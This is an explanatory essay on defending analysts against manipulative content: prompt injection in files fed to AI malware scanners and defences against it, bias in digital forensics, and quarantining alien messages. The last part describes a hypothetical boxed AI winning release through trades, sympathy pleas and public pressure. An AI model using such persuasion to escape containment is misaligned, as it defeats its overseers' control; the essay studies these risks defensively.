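| Condition | Malicious scripts detected |
|---|---|
| No added comments, average of the models | 67.3% |
| Comments make up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Comments make up more than 25% of the file | 99% |
| File smaller than 500 KB | nearly 100% |
| File larger than 3 MB, with or without added comments | 12–18% |

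The first conclusion probably changed because of the ratio of notices to code. Notices give the attacker away when they make up much of what the model reads, as a block of them does on top of a short excerpt, but a few comments in a complete script are inconspicuous.

However, the figures for ratio and size may partly measure the same thing. Twenty comments make up a far larger share of a short script than of a 3 MB one, so the scripts with less than 1 percent of comments probably include many of the large files that the models miss anyway. File size can't easily explain the drop from 90 to 67 percent, because that drop comes from adding comments to the same set of scripts. In one size group, adding 20 comments even raised detection by 4.9 percentage points.

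The language of the comments also mattered, mainly at high volumes. Russian comments raised one cheap model's detection rate by 14 percentage points. Two flagship models treated Chinese and Arabic comments as more suspicious, and some models treated Estonian comments as more trustworthy. The models were responding to an irrelevant cue, since the language of the comments didn't change how dangerous the code was.

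At 1,000 comments or more, two flagship models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Cloudflare left malformed responses out of its figures for the comment ratio. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring judgment, but it understates the risk to an automated pipeline, where a missing verdict may let a file through. The researchers also shortened 47 scripts to fit the models' limits and used a program to insert the comments, which may be less subtle than comments an attacker would write. Because all 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, the experiment could not measure false alarms. A model that flags 99 percent of heavily commented malware might also flag a harmless script with long documentation.

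Cloudflare's most important result is that the models did worst on large files with a few malicious lines among thousands of lines of ordinary library code, even when the whole file fit into the context window. An attacker with room for 3 MB of harmless code would gain more from adding it than from using any of the notices tested.

### Treating the sample as data

Cohen, Fetterman and SentinelLABS all recommend that a model treat the contents of a sample as evidence and never as instructions. The simplest method is to put the sample inside a block marked as material for analysis, which loses no information and adds almost no overhead. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, measured how much a method of this kind helps.

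The experiment used harmless programs in matched versions that behaved identically in the same tests, one clean and one with planted text. In the main test, two models (GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2) each examined 20 programs, and the planted text was meant to make them propose an unsafe action. They did so in 35 of 40 cases when the sample's text was mixed with the rest of the prompt, and never with the clean versions. When the researcher presented the same text only as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, they did so in 15. A check outside the model then denied all 15 proposals (a later section covers this kind of protection). In a further test with real analysis tools, the planted text led to no unsafe proposals in 32 sessions, so the rate depends heavily on the setup.

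Labels have other limits. A guardrail that checks the entire input can react to forbidden text inside a marked block as readily as outside it. The sample can also supply false evidence. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a program containing text that lists credential theft as one of its functions, although it has no such function. A text extractor, a decompiler and a summary tool may each report this text, which looks like three independent findings even though they all come from the same source.

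Santos-Grueiro tested this with three widely used analysis tools and 16 programs. When the models combined all three tools' reports, a rule that counted supporting records accepted the false claim in all 32 cases. A rule that first grouped records by their origin accepted none, and it kept all 32 claims that had proper support. But the software has to record each finding's origin from the time a tool extracts it, because later steps can't reliably reconstruct the origin from plain text. The final report also has to leave out the model's free-form answer, which repeated the false claim even after the rule had rejected it.

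### Removing comments and other text

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before analysis and calls this trivial but highly effective. In its experiment, removing the added comments would at best restore the original detection rate, at which the models missed about a third of the scripts. Stripping comments would also remove the planted text in FRUITSHELL, the Hades packages and GuardBreaker, because that text is all in comments.

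Removing all comments from code also removes the honest ones, which help a model understand it. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of attacks on models that look for security flaws, rejects this approach because earlier research found that comments improve detection. In one compromise it proposes, a model first analyzes the code without comments, and a second call gets both this analysis and the full code. In another, a separate model deletes only the comments it cannot verify against the code. Both need an extra model call, and in the second, the model that deletes comments has to read the hostile text.

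Compiled programs normally contain no source comments. The passages in Skynet and Gaslight are part of the programs' data, alongside text that an analyst needs. SentinelLABS learned the names of Gaslight's 15 settings and most of its remote commands from readable text in the file. Deleting all text would have removed the false error messages, but also much of the evidence about what the program can do. Cloudflare also suggests giving variables neutral names so that a friendly name can't sway the model, but this can remove useful clues too.

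SentinelLABS goes further and advises developers to be ready to keep hostile content out of the model entirely. To remove only the hostile text, a filter has to recognize it. Frichette's test string was easy to block because it never varied, but ordinary prose is harder to block. Santos-Grueiro cites research in which a filter found all 20 attacks in a plain list of a program's text, but only 15 of 24 planted functions in decompiled code. Attacks adapted to a second kind of filter, a trained classifier, got past it in 13 of 20 cases.

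The strictest version is to give the model no text from the sample and leave suspicious files to conventional tools. These tools work on all the samples in which the attacker has only added text for a language model. Socket lists pattern matching, tests for scrambled data and rules about behavior among the checks that still work on the Hades packages. Cohen's sample was a package that supposedly contained only type definitions. Such a package has no reason to run code during installation, so a simple rule could have caught it. Juraj Janosik of ESET told Markovic that some of these methods may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. But the team loses the model's ability to work through deliberately obscure code and explain it in plain language, which was the reason for using a model.

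### When the analysis stops

Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a missing result and sending the file to static analysis, a sandbox or a person. Frichette adds that the software should detect refusals explicitly, clear the conversation before trying again and raise an alert when refusals become more frequent. The same rules would cover Gaslight's fake errors if the software itself recorded whether the disk was full or the access token had expired, because it could then check the model's stated reason for stopping.

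This takes time, mostly that of human analysts. Suppose that a company scans 10,000 packages a day, that ten are malicious and one of those ten carries text that stops the model, and that the model also fails to finish one harmless package in 500, or about 20 a day. A person then has to review 21 packages a day, one of which is malicious. That rate is much higher than the original one in 1,000, so a stopped analysis is a useful warning sign, but about 95 percent of the warnings are false. The rate of false alarms may be higher in fields such as biology, where legitimate software can contain text that triggers a guardrail. An attacker could also lengthen the queue on purpose. ESET warns of text that steers AI agents toward steps requiring human review, which would delay the response.

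Text planted in a file to manipulate its analyst can be stronger evidence about the file than the interruption it causes. Cohen points out that the text's presence is informative whatever the model concludes. Fetterman argues that such text is always detectable because a model has to be able to read it. This is convincing for a comment that addresses AI models by name, but less so for an ordinary-looking false description of what a function does, which looks the same as an honest one until somebody checks the code. Researchers also tend to find the conspicuous texts first, so the documented cases probably make the technique look cruder than it is.

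## Digital forensics: isolated evidence and the examiner's exposure to context

A court needs to know that the data an examiner analyzed is the data the police seized. CyBOK's *Forensics*, an academic reference text, notes that digital information is easy to modify, so forensic examiners follow strict handling rules. Most of these rules protect the artifact from the analyst, whereas a malware sandbox mainly protects other machines from the artifact.

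### From seizure to working copy

Suppose the police trace the sender of the file and the ten-page letter, and seize his phone and laptop. An officer puts the phone in a bag that blocks radio signals, because otherwise the owner could erase it remotely and incoming messages would change its contents.

At the laboratory, an examiner removes the laptop's drive and connects it to her computer through a write blocker, a device that lets her computer read the drive but not write to it. Without one, her operating system could alter the drive just by opening it, for instance by updating when files were last used. She then makes an image, a bit-for-bit copy that includes deleted files whose space the laptop has not yet reused. *Basic forensic methodology*, a practitioners' guide, puts imaging before all other steps. It has the examiner compute a cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint that malware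 analysts look up, before and after imaging, because matching hashes show that the copy is exact.

The examiner stores the original drive and works on a copy of the image, so a mistake can damage only that copy and another expert can repeat the analysis. A chain-of-custody log records who held the drive, when and why. The log is necessary because a hash can show that the data hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the drive came from a particular laptop.

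The procedure works less well on newer devices. A solid-state drive may clear deleted data on its own, even behind a write blocker. Most phones encrypt their storage, so an examiner often has to unlock the phone and request the data from it while it is running. In a 2022 review, NIST nevertheless considered established techniques reliable when examiners use them appropriately, but warned that an examination may not find all the evidence.

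The write blocker, the image, the hash, the working copy and the custody log all protect the evidence from the people who handle it, but they do little to protect the examiner's computer. A write blocker still lets the computer read hostile files, and a hostile file has a valid hash like any other. The shielded bag protects both the phone and the laboratory's wireless network by keeping the phone from connecting. Examiners can protect the laboratory's other systems by opening the copy on an air-gapped machine.

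### What an air gap stops

An air gap stops any attack that needs a live connection. Code on the isolated machine can't receive commands from its author, send files back or spread to the office network. It can still run, damage the machine and falsify what the examiner sees on the screen. Evidence and software updates also have to be moved onto the machine and reports moved off it, often on a USB drive.

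*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec, 2011) analyzes Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that targeted industrial controllers. Engineers program these controllers from Windows computers that usually have no internet connection. Stuxnet copied itself to USB drives and exploited a Windows flaw that ran its code as soon as someone viewed a drive's contents. When it reached the right kind of controller, it changed the controller's code and hid the change from anyone who inspected the code through the infected computer.

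ESET described a more recent case in *Mind the (air) gap* (2024). An espionage group called GoldenJackal stole data from isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus and later attacked a government organization in an EU country, in a campaign that lasted until March 2024. In the embassy attack, a program on an internet-connected computer copied malware onto a USB drive when someone inserted one. On the isolated computer, the malware collected information and saved it to the drive. When the drive was returned to the connected computer, that computer sent the information to the attackers. ESET believes the attackers got the malware to run on the isolated computer by disguising it as a folder on the drive, with a folder's icon and a familiar name, so that the user would click on it.

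These routes are typical. In an earlier survey, *Jumping the air gap* (2021), ESET examined 17 sets of malware built to attack air-gapped networks and found that all of them used USB drives. A laboratory can reduce the risk by sending data in on write-once discs and letting out only short plain-text reports. Neither measure would stop the ten-page letter, because the analyst's report would repeat its argument outside the isolated room.

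### When a phone attacks the forensic software

The examiner's tools are exposed to everything on a seized device. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces software for copying and reading the contents of phones. Its UFED software backs up the phone to a Windows computer, and its Physical Analyzer converts the backup's files into a form people can browse.

*Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective* (moxie0, 2021), written in April 2021 by the founder of the messaging app Signal, reported serious flaws in both products. Every app on a phone stores data in its own format, so the software has to interpret untrusted files. Some of its components were badly out of date, including one for handling video that dated from 2012 and lacked more than a hundred later security updates. Signal's team found that a single specially formatted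 file in any app could run arbitrary code on the examiner's computer during a scan. In a video, they used such a file to display a harmless message.

According to moxie0, an attacker's code could also add or remove messages, photos and contacts in the current report, in reports from earlier scans and in future ones, without any detectable change in timestamps or checksums. Hashing the disk image would not prevent this, because the report could be false even if the hash showed that the image was intact. If the attack took place during copying, the examiner would hash data that was already wrong.

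Signal had a motive for the disclosure, because Cellebrite had recently announced that its software could read Signal messages from unlocked phones. Stanford CIS (2021), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, describes the post as apparent retaliation. Signal offered to share technical details only if Cellebrite disclosed the flaws it used to get into phones. The post ended with a sarcastic announcement that future versions of Signal would place decorative files on some users' phones, which many readers took as a threat.

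Cellebrite sent its customers a security update within days and made one method of extracting iPhone data available only in UFED. It told them it had found no case of anyone exploiting the flaw in real use. In Maryland, a defense lawyer asked for a new trial in a case involving Cellebrite evidence. Stanford CIS explains that the flaws mattered in court even without a known attack because they undermined the tools' purpose, which is to produce evidence a court can rely on.

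An air gap would have kept the hostile code from sending data out, but not from rewriting reports stored on the same computer. Examiners can reduce this risk by processing each phone in a fresh virtual machine and moving finished reports elsewhere before the next phone arrives. They can also extract the data again with another company's software and compare the results, because one file is unlikely to exploit two unrelated programs in the same way.

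### The same evidence with different stories

None of these precautions limits what the examiner knows about the case. A teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) has investigators ask who was involved and what happened, when, where and how, before they collect any digital evidence. The answers guide the search, but they can also give an examiner an account of what happened before she has seen any data.

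In 2021 Nina Sunde of the Norwegian Police University College and Itiel Dror of University College London published the first experiment on how such stories affect digital forensic examiners. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* gives the main results. The participants were 53 examiners from eight countries, and The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court* adds that most worked in Norway. Everyone received the same 3 GB evidence file, with the typical contents of a work computer, and had four to five hours to analyze it and write a report. All were told that someone had leaked confidential information. The researchers then divided them into four groups:

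- The strong-guilt group learned that the suspect had confessed.
- The weak-guilt group learned of a wage conflict in which the suspect had sided with the workers.
- The innocence group received information suggesting that the suspect was innocent.
- The control group received no further information.

The researchers selected 11 traces in the file, such as emails and chats, none of them complex to find. No examiner found all 11. Two thirds found between five and eight, and about a quarter found four or fewer. The innocence group found the fewest traces, and the weak-guilt group found significantly more. The strong-guilt group did about as well as the control group, so the confession had less effect than the vague story about wages, possibly because a confession seems to settle the case and leaves the examiner less to look for than an ambiguous motive does.

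All 11 traces were in the file, so the experiment mainly measured how much evidence the examiners noticed, and those who suspected guilt did not invent any. The innocence group's result is the worrying one for work on suspect files, because an analyst who reads the letter first and comes to believe that the program is harmless may find less of the evidence. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because each group had only about 13 members.

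Examiners also disagreed with others who had received the same story. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient on which 0.80 or above is strong and below 0.667 is inadequate. The highest values for the examiners' observations were 0.51 in the strong-guilt group and 0.44 in the innocence group. Bastian, in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*, notes that consistency was also low in their interpretations and conclusions. So if two analysts disagree about a file, they might have disagreed even without the letter.

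Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. Forensic Resources' *Results from a black box study for digital forensic examiners* summarizes a NIST test in which 77 people completed a mock phone examination and 102 a mock hard-drive examination. Completing a certification program was the only part of their background that correlated with better scores. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, argues that expertise can even increase bias, because experts have stronger expectations and pay attention more selectively.

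The evidence from other kinds of forensic work is broader. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko that found confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects, in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Software can also create the expectation. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an unknown offender's face with possible matches and judged a face more similar when told that the software had given it a high score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. An analyst who sees a sandbox's verdict before reading the log may be influenced in the same way.

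Dror calls the belief that people can overcome bias by willpower a fallacy, and adds that trying to do so can make bias worse. Many of the examiners in the 2021 experiment said they had tested competing hypotheses to stay objective. In *Researcher Nina Sunde on Reducing Bias in Digital Forensic Analysis*, Sunde told Forensic Focus that most had done this only in their heads, which may not work. She recommends writing the hypotheses down.

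### Recording a judgment before seeing the context

In 2004 senior FBI examiners wrongly declared, with complete certainty, that a fingerprint connected to the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) lists several things that could have biased them. They compared the two prints side by side without first evaluating each on its own, and they knew Mayfield was on a watch list. The examiners who verified the match knew a colleague had already declared one.

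*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposes a procedure called linear sequential unmasking to prevent errors of this kind. The examiner analyzes the print from the crime scene and records her findings and her confidence in them before she sees the suspect's print. The procedure limits how far she may revise her findings afterwards.

Dror and Kukucka published an expanded form in 2021 for all forensic decisions, including those that involve no comparison. It orders information by three criteria. Biasing power is how strongly a piece of information pushes the examiner toward a conclusion, objectivity is how little room it leaves for different interpretations, and relevance is how essential it is to the task. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5, where higher numbers mean more biasing, more subjective and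 less relevant. They recommend that a case manager who doesn't do the analysis fill in the worksheet before anything reaches the examiner. The examiner then sees information with high ratings late or not at all.

The worksheet for the file and the letter might look like this. The ratings are invented, except those for a colleague's verdict, which Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | When the analyst sees it |
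|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's code and sandbox log | 1 | 2 | 1 | First |
| Mail server records of how the file arrived | 2 | 1 | 2 | Second |
| The letter's factual claims, in a plain list | 4 | 3 | 2 | After she has recorded a judgment |
| The full letter, with its famous name and deadline | 5 | 5 | 4 | Last, if at all |
| A colleague's verdict on the file | 4 | 3 | 5 | Not before her final verdict |

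The case manager also replaces the names that the program's maker chose, such as "update check," with neutral labels.

The analyst then finds that the program tries to contact an unknown server as soon as it starts. She writes that it may be checking for an update or fetching commands from someone who controls it, puts the chance that it is malicious at 40 percent, and decides not to release it. She also notes that looking for a digital signature check would help distinguish the two explanations, because a well-made updater uses one to confirm who made a download before running it.

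Next she receives the list of claims, including the statement from page four that the program checks for updates. The statement sounds reasonable, and she lowers her estimate to 15 percent. Under the rules that Quigley-McBride and colleagues describe, she must document and justify this change. When she tries, she notices that the letter contains no new fact about the program, only a claim that one of her two explanations is true. She therefore runs the check she had noted. It shows that the program would run anything the server sent, without looking for a signature, so she keeps the file in quarantine.

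The letter persuaded her in this version of the story too, but the earlier record saved her. It let her compare her new opinion with one the letter had not influenced, and it gave her a test she had chosen before she knew which result would suit the sender.

A second analyst should then examine the program without knowing the first one's verdict. Dror reports that in April 2024 an Oregon court excluded testimony that a second firearms examiner had confirmed a result, because that examiner had known the first one's conclusion.

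Keeping the letter from the analysts also prevents other people from counting it twice. Dror describes the same problem when eyewitness accounts influence a DNA expert. Suppose a manager thinks the file is equally likely to be harmless or malicious, and that such a letter is three times as likely to accompany a harmless file as a malicious one. After reading the letter, she should put the odds at 3 to 1 in favor of harmless, or 75 percent. If the analyst then calls the file harmless only because of the same letter, that verdict gives her no new evidence. If she treats it as separate evidence of equal strength, she will raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

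### When context is necessary, and who withholds it

Withholding information can also cause errors. To avoid bias, the forensic pathologist who performed George Floyd's autopsy in 2020 chose not to watch the video of his arrest beforehand. *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka* (Freeman and Strömmer, 2021) argues that this was a serious mistake, because the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are the starting point for the investigation. The autopsy found fentanyl and heart disease but no overt injury to the airway. These findings could mislead someone who didn't know that an officer had knelt on Floyd's neck.

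Sunde has a similar concern about digital evidence. She told Forensic Focus that an examiner with too little context is like someone walking into a library, and that people may have to decide case by case what is irrelevant. The security team's analyst might also waste days if nobody told her what the program was supposed to do.

Defenders of the procedure reply that it mainly changes the order of information. Dror would let investigators hear the police theory after they have formed their own from the evidence. A pathologist could likewise record the physical findings, watch the video, and then decide on the cause of death. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* discusses another argument, that context makes decisions more accurate. It cites William Thompson's analysis, in which irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, which can markedly increase the risk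 of convicting an innocent person. This doesn't answer Freeman and Strömmer, who defend the use of relevant context.

They also propose checking whether the conclusion would change if details that shouldn't matter were different. In their example, the investigator imagines a different victim and a different assailant in otherwise identical circumstances. The analyst could ask whether she would accept the explanation on page four if it came from an unknown person instead of a famous one.

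Staffing is a more practical obstacle, because somebody has to read the material to decide what the examiner may see, and many laboratories are short-staffed. The Justice Gap quotes Gillian Tully, then the UK's outgoing forensic science regulator, on capacity shortfalls in digital forensics that had been clear for many years. According to the review *Decision-making at the crime scene*, it is also unclear how investigators could apply the expanded procedure at crime scenes.

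Quigley-McBride and colleagues answer that a peer can do the sorting, or examiners can fill in the worksheet themselves after a short training session. The second option is much weaker, because examiners have to read the letter to rate it. But even in a team of two, one person can open the mail and the other can examine the program. A lone analyst can at least inspect the program and write down her opinion before she opens the letter.

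It is still uncertain how well the procedure works in digital forensics. The experiments give better evidence that context biases people than that the procedure helps. Sunde told Forensic Focus that researchers still needed to find out whether it was feasible in her field and whether it introduced other biases. *System Bias in the Interorganisational Environment of Digital Forensics* (vom Kolke, Sunde and Bjørkelo, 2025) presents CLARUS, an EU and UK research project that has been working on ways to prevent bias in digital examinations and in communication between organizations.

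### When the evidence is designed to bias

All these experiments concern accidental bias. The researchers wrote misleading stories, but they didn't test many versions and keep the one that fooled the most examiners. In ordinary casework, an officer who mentions a confession usually isn't trying to distort the analysis. Dror discusses intentional bias among police and experts but sets it aside to concentrate on the unintended kind. Researchers do study deliberate tampering, and *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments* (Schneider, Düsel and colleagues, 2022) covers how to design such studies. But falsifying data is a different task from steering an examiner with true or plausible information.

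The difference affects the basic rule of starting with the evidence. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate crime scene samples lowest for biasing power, though they note that some samples carry biasing information themselves. An adversary can build such information into his sample. If he knows that the analyst will see the program before the letter, he can write code that looks like an ordinary updater, so that she reaches the wrong conclusion on her own. The letter then only has to support that conclusion, and the record of her first judgment will make the mistake look well founded.

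The procedure also requires something the analyst can examine before the persuasive part. The security team has a program to test, but if it had received only the letter, the letter would be both the evidence and the source of bias. The analyst could still write down what she believed beforehand and what would change her mind, but she would have no findings of her own to compare with the letter.

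## Proposals to quarantine a message from extraterrestrials

Astronomers who received a radio message from another civilization could work out where the signal came from, but most of what they learned about the sender's intentions would come from the sender. Nobody has received such a message, so the work on quarantining one consists of arguments, rough calculations and one public rehearsal with a simulated signal.

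### Carrigan's proposal

In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), Richard Carrigan, a physicist at the US particle physics laboratory Fermilab, proposed that SETI scientists decontaminate signals because they might contain harmful information. He developed the idea further in a 2006 paper. He knew the main objection was that the logic of Earth's computers is too idiosyncratic for alien code to infect them, and he wanted researchers to test this claim before relying on it.

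Carrigan thought the danger depended on the size of the message. Space.com's *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses* (2003) reports that he saw little need for precautions with a beacon that repeats less than 100 kilobytes every ten seconds or so. As plain text, that would be about 50 pages, which a few people could read in full. But a sender could send much more. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) summarizes his estimates that a desktop operating system took up about 1 gigabyte and that an education through graduate school would fit into 1 to 10 gigabytes. At the transmission rate he assumed, about 100 kilobits a second, a gigabyte would arrive in less than a day, but reading that much English text would take one person more than five years of full-time work.

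A sender would almost certainly compress a message of that size. Compression software looks for repetition, stores a recurring passage once and replaces each later occurrence with a short code. Garrett warns that highly compressed data may be practically indistinguishable from a random signal. To read it, the recipient needs the rules for reversing the compression. On Earth the recipient usually has the right software already, but an alien sender can't count on that, so the message has to include its own decoding instructions in uncompressed form. Carrigan thought the sender would want to make them completely clear. Before they could read most of the message, the recipients would have to run the sender's procedure, which could take billions of steps and therefore require a computer.

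Size can also hide a message's purpose. Analysts might study the first thousand pages, find only mathematics and chemistry, and never reach the part that matters. Carrigan therefore wanted to understand the motivation of a message "before reading too much of it," and compared the analysts to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens. This would be difficult because the message would be the main evidence of a distant sender's motives.

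SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005) reports that Carrigan modeled his proposed quarantine on the one for the first Moon rocks in 1969. He wanted protective measures in place before any signal arrived, and a workshop that included computer and language specialists from outside SETI. According to Information Security News' *Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker*, he also wanted the SETI network to have safety features that would trap a harmful signal before it reached the internet. At the time, the SETI@home project was sending telescope data to millions of home computers for processing.

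Carrigan also called for ways to "denature" signals, or make them harmless, as heat disables a protein. Dangerzone, the program that turns documents into pictures of their pages, can do this to an office file because its developers know how to display the file's format, but nobody would know how to display an alien format.

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, told Space.com that there wasn't much to worry about. He said that radio searches average the incoming signal over seconds or minutes, which smooths away any detailed content. He conceded that searches for laser flashes offer less protection. Averaging protects astronomers only while they are searching, because once they had found a signal, they would try to record all of it.

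### Why a blind virus would fail

Marcus Leech, a Canadian computer security expert, wrote the most detailed reply to Carrigan. In *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, he calculated the odds that a sender could infect a computer without knowing how it works. His assumptions were generous to the sender, who knows that people use binary code and 8-bit bytes, guesses the approximate size of memory addresses and understands buffer overflows. He also assumed that the astronomers record every bit of the signal.

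Data that overflows a buffer can overwrite the return address, the place in memory where the processor will continue after finishing its current task. The program keeps this address near the buffer, in a region called the stack. An attacker who knows the layout can replace the return address with the location of code he has put in the buffer.

The alien hacker doesn't know the layout. For the sake of argument, Leech assumed about 10⁸ possible stack layouts for SETI software and about 10⁹ possible values for the new address. Both guesses have to be right in the same attempt, so the chance of success is

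1 / (10⁸ × 10⁹) = 1 / 10¹⁷.

Sending every combination at 10 kilobytes a second would take about 80 million years, even if each attempt were only 256 bytes long. On average, the hacker would succeed in half that time.

A successful attempt would only let the hacker choose what the processor runs next. He would also need a working program for a processor he has never seen. Leech estimated that about one in 10¹⁹⁹¹ random sequences of 800 bytes would spread to other computers and then damage them. He put the number of possible sequences too high, at 10²⁰⁰⁰ instead of about 10¹⁹²⁷, but the correction doesn't help the hacker. Leech's figure for the stack layouts is also a guess. If the 10¹⁷ combinations were too many by a factor of a million, sending them all would take about 80 years, but guessing the program would still be hopeless.

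Hackers on Earth do break into programs they can't inspect, because they can send an input, see how the program responds and adjust the next one. With this feedback at each stage, the alien hacker could find the layout first and the address afterwards, in at most 1.1 billion attempts (10⁸ + 10⁹). But even from the nearest star, about four light-years away, he would wait at least eight years for each response, and he would get one only if somebody on Earth sent it.

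Leech's calculation is convincing for a virus whose sender knows nothing about the target. A reader of Centauri Dreams inferred from the same point that if a signal did work as a virus, that would be strong evidence that it was not extraterrestrial. A hoaxer on Earth could study astronomers' software, so ordinary malware precautions make sense for SETI data even if alien viruses are impossible.

### A message that explains how to run it

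The same reader described a more plausible danger, which he compared to a Trojan horse. A message could start with counting and simple logic, use these to define a computer of the sender's design with a few basic operations, and then supply a program for it. The recipients would write an emulator, software that imitates the computer, and run the program on it.

None of Leech's odds apply to this message, because the sender doesn't have to guess a stack layout, an address or a type of processor. The recipients adapt their own computers to the program, and they only have to understand the description and decide to follow it. The sender therefore needs to persuade them rather than exploit a buffer overflow, and their curiosity about what the program does may be enough.

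An emulator is also a sandbox. If the machine described in the message has no disk or network connection, the program can't reach one, and at first it has as little information about the real computer as Leech's hacker had. But a program that exchanges messages with its operators gets immediate feedback, which the hacker didn't. The reader thought that a program on an isolated machine posed little direct threat, but expected people all over the world to run it once the signal was public.

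A message that works only through its meaning doesn't need a computer, but its sender would have to influence a species unfamiliar to it. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022) note in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* that people haven't learned to translate the communications of dolphins, a related species they can study closely. Even the Arecibo message, which astronomers sent to a star cluster in 1974 and meant to be easy to decode, now seems too obscure for most humans. A distant sender also couldn't test drafts on people. A fixed text could plausibly affect people by accident, but it is much less likely to manipulate them precisely.

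A program that could learn would remove this obstacle too, because it could study its readers after it arrived.

### From a printed page to a prisoner on the Moon

*Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) builds its argument around such a program but first considers simpler messages. A short threat to destroy the Sun could cause panic whether or not it was true, and a longer text could demoralize its readers.

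Analysts could print some messages and study them away from any computer, so that only the meaning could do harm. For example, an astronomer published a practice message in 2017 whose 1,902,341 bits form pictures when arranged correctly as black and white dots. If a single site received a message once, its staff might be able to contain or destroy it, but containment would be impossible if the signal repeated and amateurs could pick it up.

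More complex messages would have to be analyzed on a computer. Hippke and Learned's examples are large technical diagrams, algorithms and compressed data, whose decompression instructions are themselves code. Even the typesetting language that scientists use for equations can express any computer program. Carrigan proposed using isolated machines, and Hippke and Learned consider whether any isolation could be good enough.

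They imagine a message that introduces itself as friendly and contains a galactic library in the form of an AI, which will learn the reader's language and answer questions. A small government group keeps the message secret and builds a computer on the Moon to run it, with remote-controlled fusion bombs to end the experiment. The bombs are useful only if somebody decides to use them, and the AI can influence that decision through the conversation:

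1. **Trade.** The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10 percent more computing capacity. The exchange seems reasonable, but it establishes a trade with no clear limit. If the cure turns out to be plans for tiny machines that nobody understands, the group has to decide whether to build them.
2. **Sympathy.** One night the AI offers a guard the cure for his dying daughter at a small price. It might also report terrible pain from a defect in its computer, so that keeping it confined seems cruel.
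3. **Public pressure.** Somebody leaks the secret. People begin to demand the AI's release for religious or philosophical reasons, or because it has promised to cure diseases. A democratic government would find it hard to resist a majority, and a dictatorship that resisted would eventually fall.
4. **Release.** With some chance of escape in every period, the AI will sooner or later be free.

Hippke and Learned assert that a sufficiently intelligent AI can talk or trick its way out of even a well-designed box. They take this from earlier work on AI boxing, which the next section examines. They add that the persuasion could reach beyond the gatekeeper to his family, the press and voters, whom the usual box isn't designed to protect. They show that each step could happen, but don't estimate how likely any of them is. For example, the group could refuse the first trade, or read a cure for cancer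 without building anything.

Their title also claims less than it seems to. They show that nobody can decontaminate a complex message *with certainty*, but a malware sandbox can't guarantee safety either, since its isolation software may have an unknown flaw. Analysts use sandboxes anyway, because a small risk is acceptable if the benefit is large enough.

### Is release only a matter of time?

The last step of the argument is a claim about probability. Let p be the chance of release in any month in which the AI is still confined. If p never changes, the chance of release within n months is

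1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the risk of release is 0.1 percent a month, the chance of release within 100 years, or 1,200 months, is about 70 percent. The chance keeps rising toward 100 percent after that, as Hippke and Learned expect.

A confined AI may never be released, even if the monthly risk of release never falls to zero. If the risk starts at 0.1 percent and halves every month, the monthly risks add up to 0.2 percent. The total chance of release can't exceed this sum, however long the AI is confined. Release is certain in the long run only if the sum of the monthly risks grows without limit.

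| Monthly risk for each box | Boxes | Duration | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 1 | 1 year | 1.2% |
| 0.1%, constant | 1 | 100 years | 70% |
| 0.01%, constant | 1 | 100 years | 11% |
| 0.1%, halving every month | 1 | Unlimited | Under 0.2% |
| 0.1%, constant | 100 | 1 year | 70% |

It is hard to say which row is most realistic. The risk might fall as the operators repair weaknesses and learn which requests to refuse, but halving every month is very fast and would leave less than a thousandth of the original risk after ten months. The risk could also rise, because the AI would learn about its guards and a campaign for its release could grow. A fixed end date is a more dependable safeguard than hoping the risk will decline. If the group deletes the AI after a year and nobody else has a copy, the group has to accept only the risk in the first row.

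The last row assumes that 100 independent teams each run the AI in their own box. Together, they take on as much risk in one year as a single team would in a century. The number of copies therefore matters as much as the quality of each box, a factor missing from Hippke and Learned's scenario of a single secret computer on the Moon.

Despite their paper's title, Hippke and Learned "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message. They consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, although they calculate neither. Anyone unwilling to accept any risk would have to destroy a complex message unread. Hippke and Learned also advise humanity to send plain text, images or music instead of code in its own transmissions, since a recipient could read these without an advanced computer.

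### What the 2026 Declaration asks for

Official guidance for SETI researchers favors distribution over containment. It comes from the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), an independent organization that first adopted rules for a detection in 1989 and revised them in 2010. The current version is the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (June 1, 2026). According to *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026), the academy's SETI committee approved it in a vote between December 2025 and January 2026, and the board of trustees then adopted it. The declaration does not bind any government or company.

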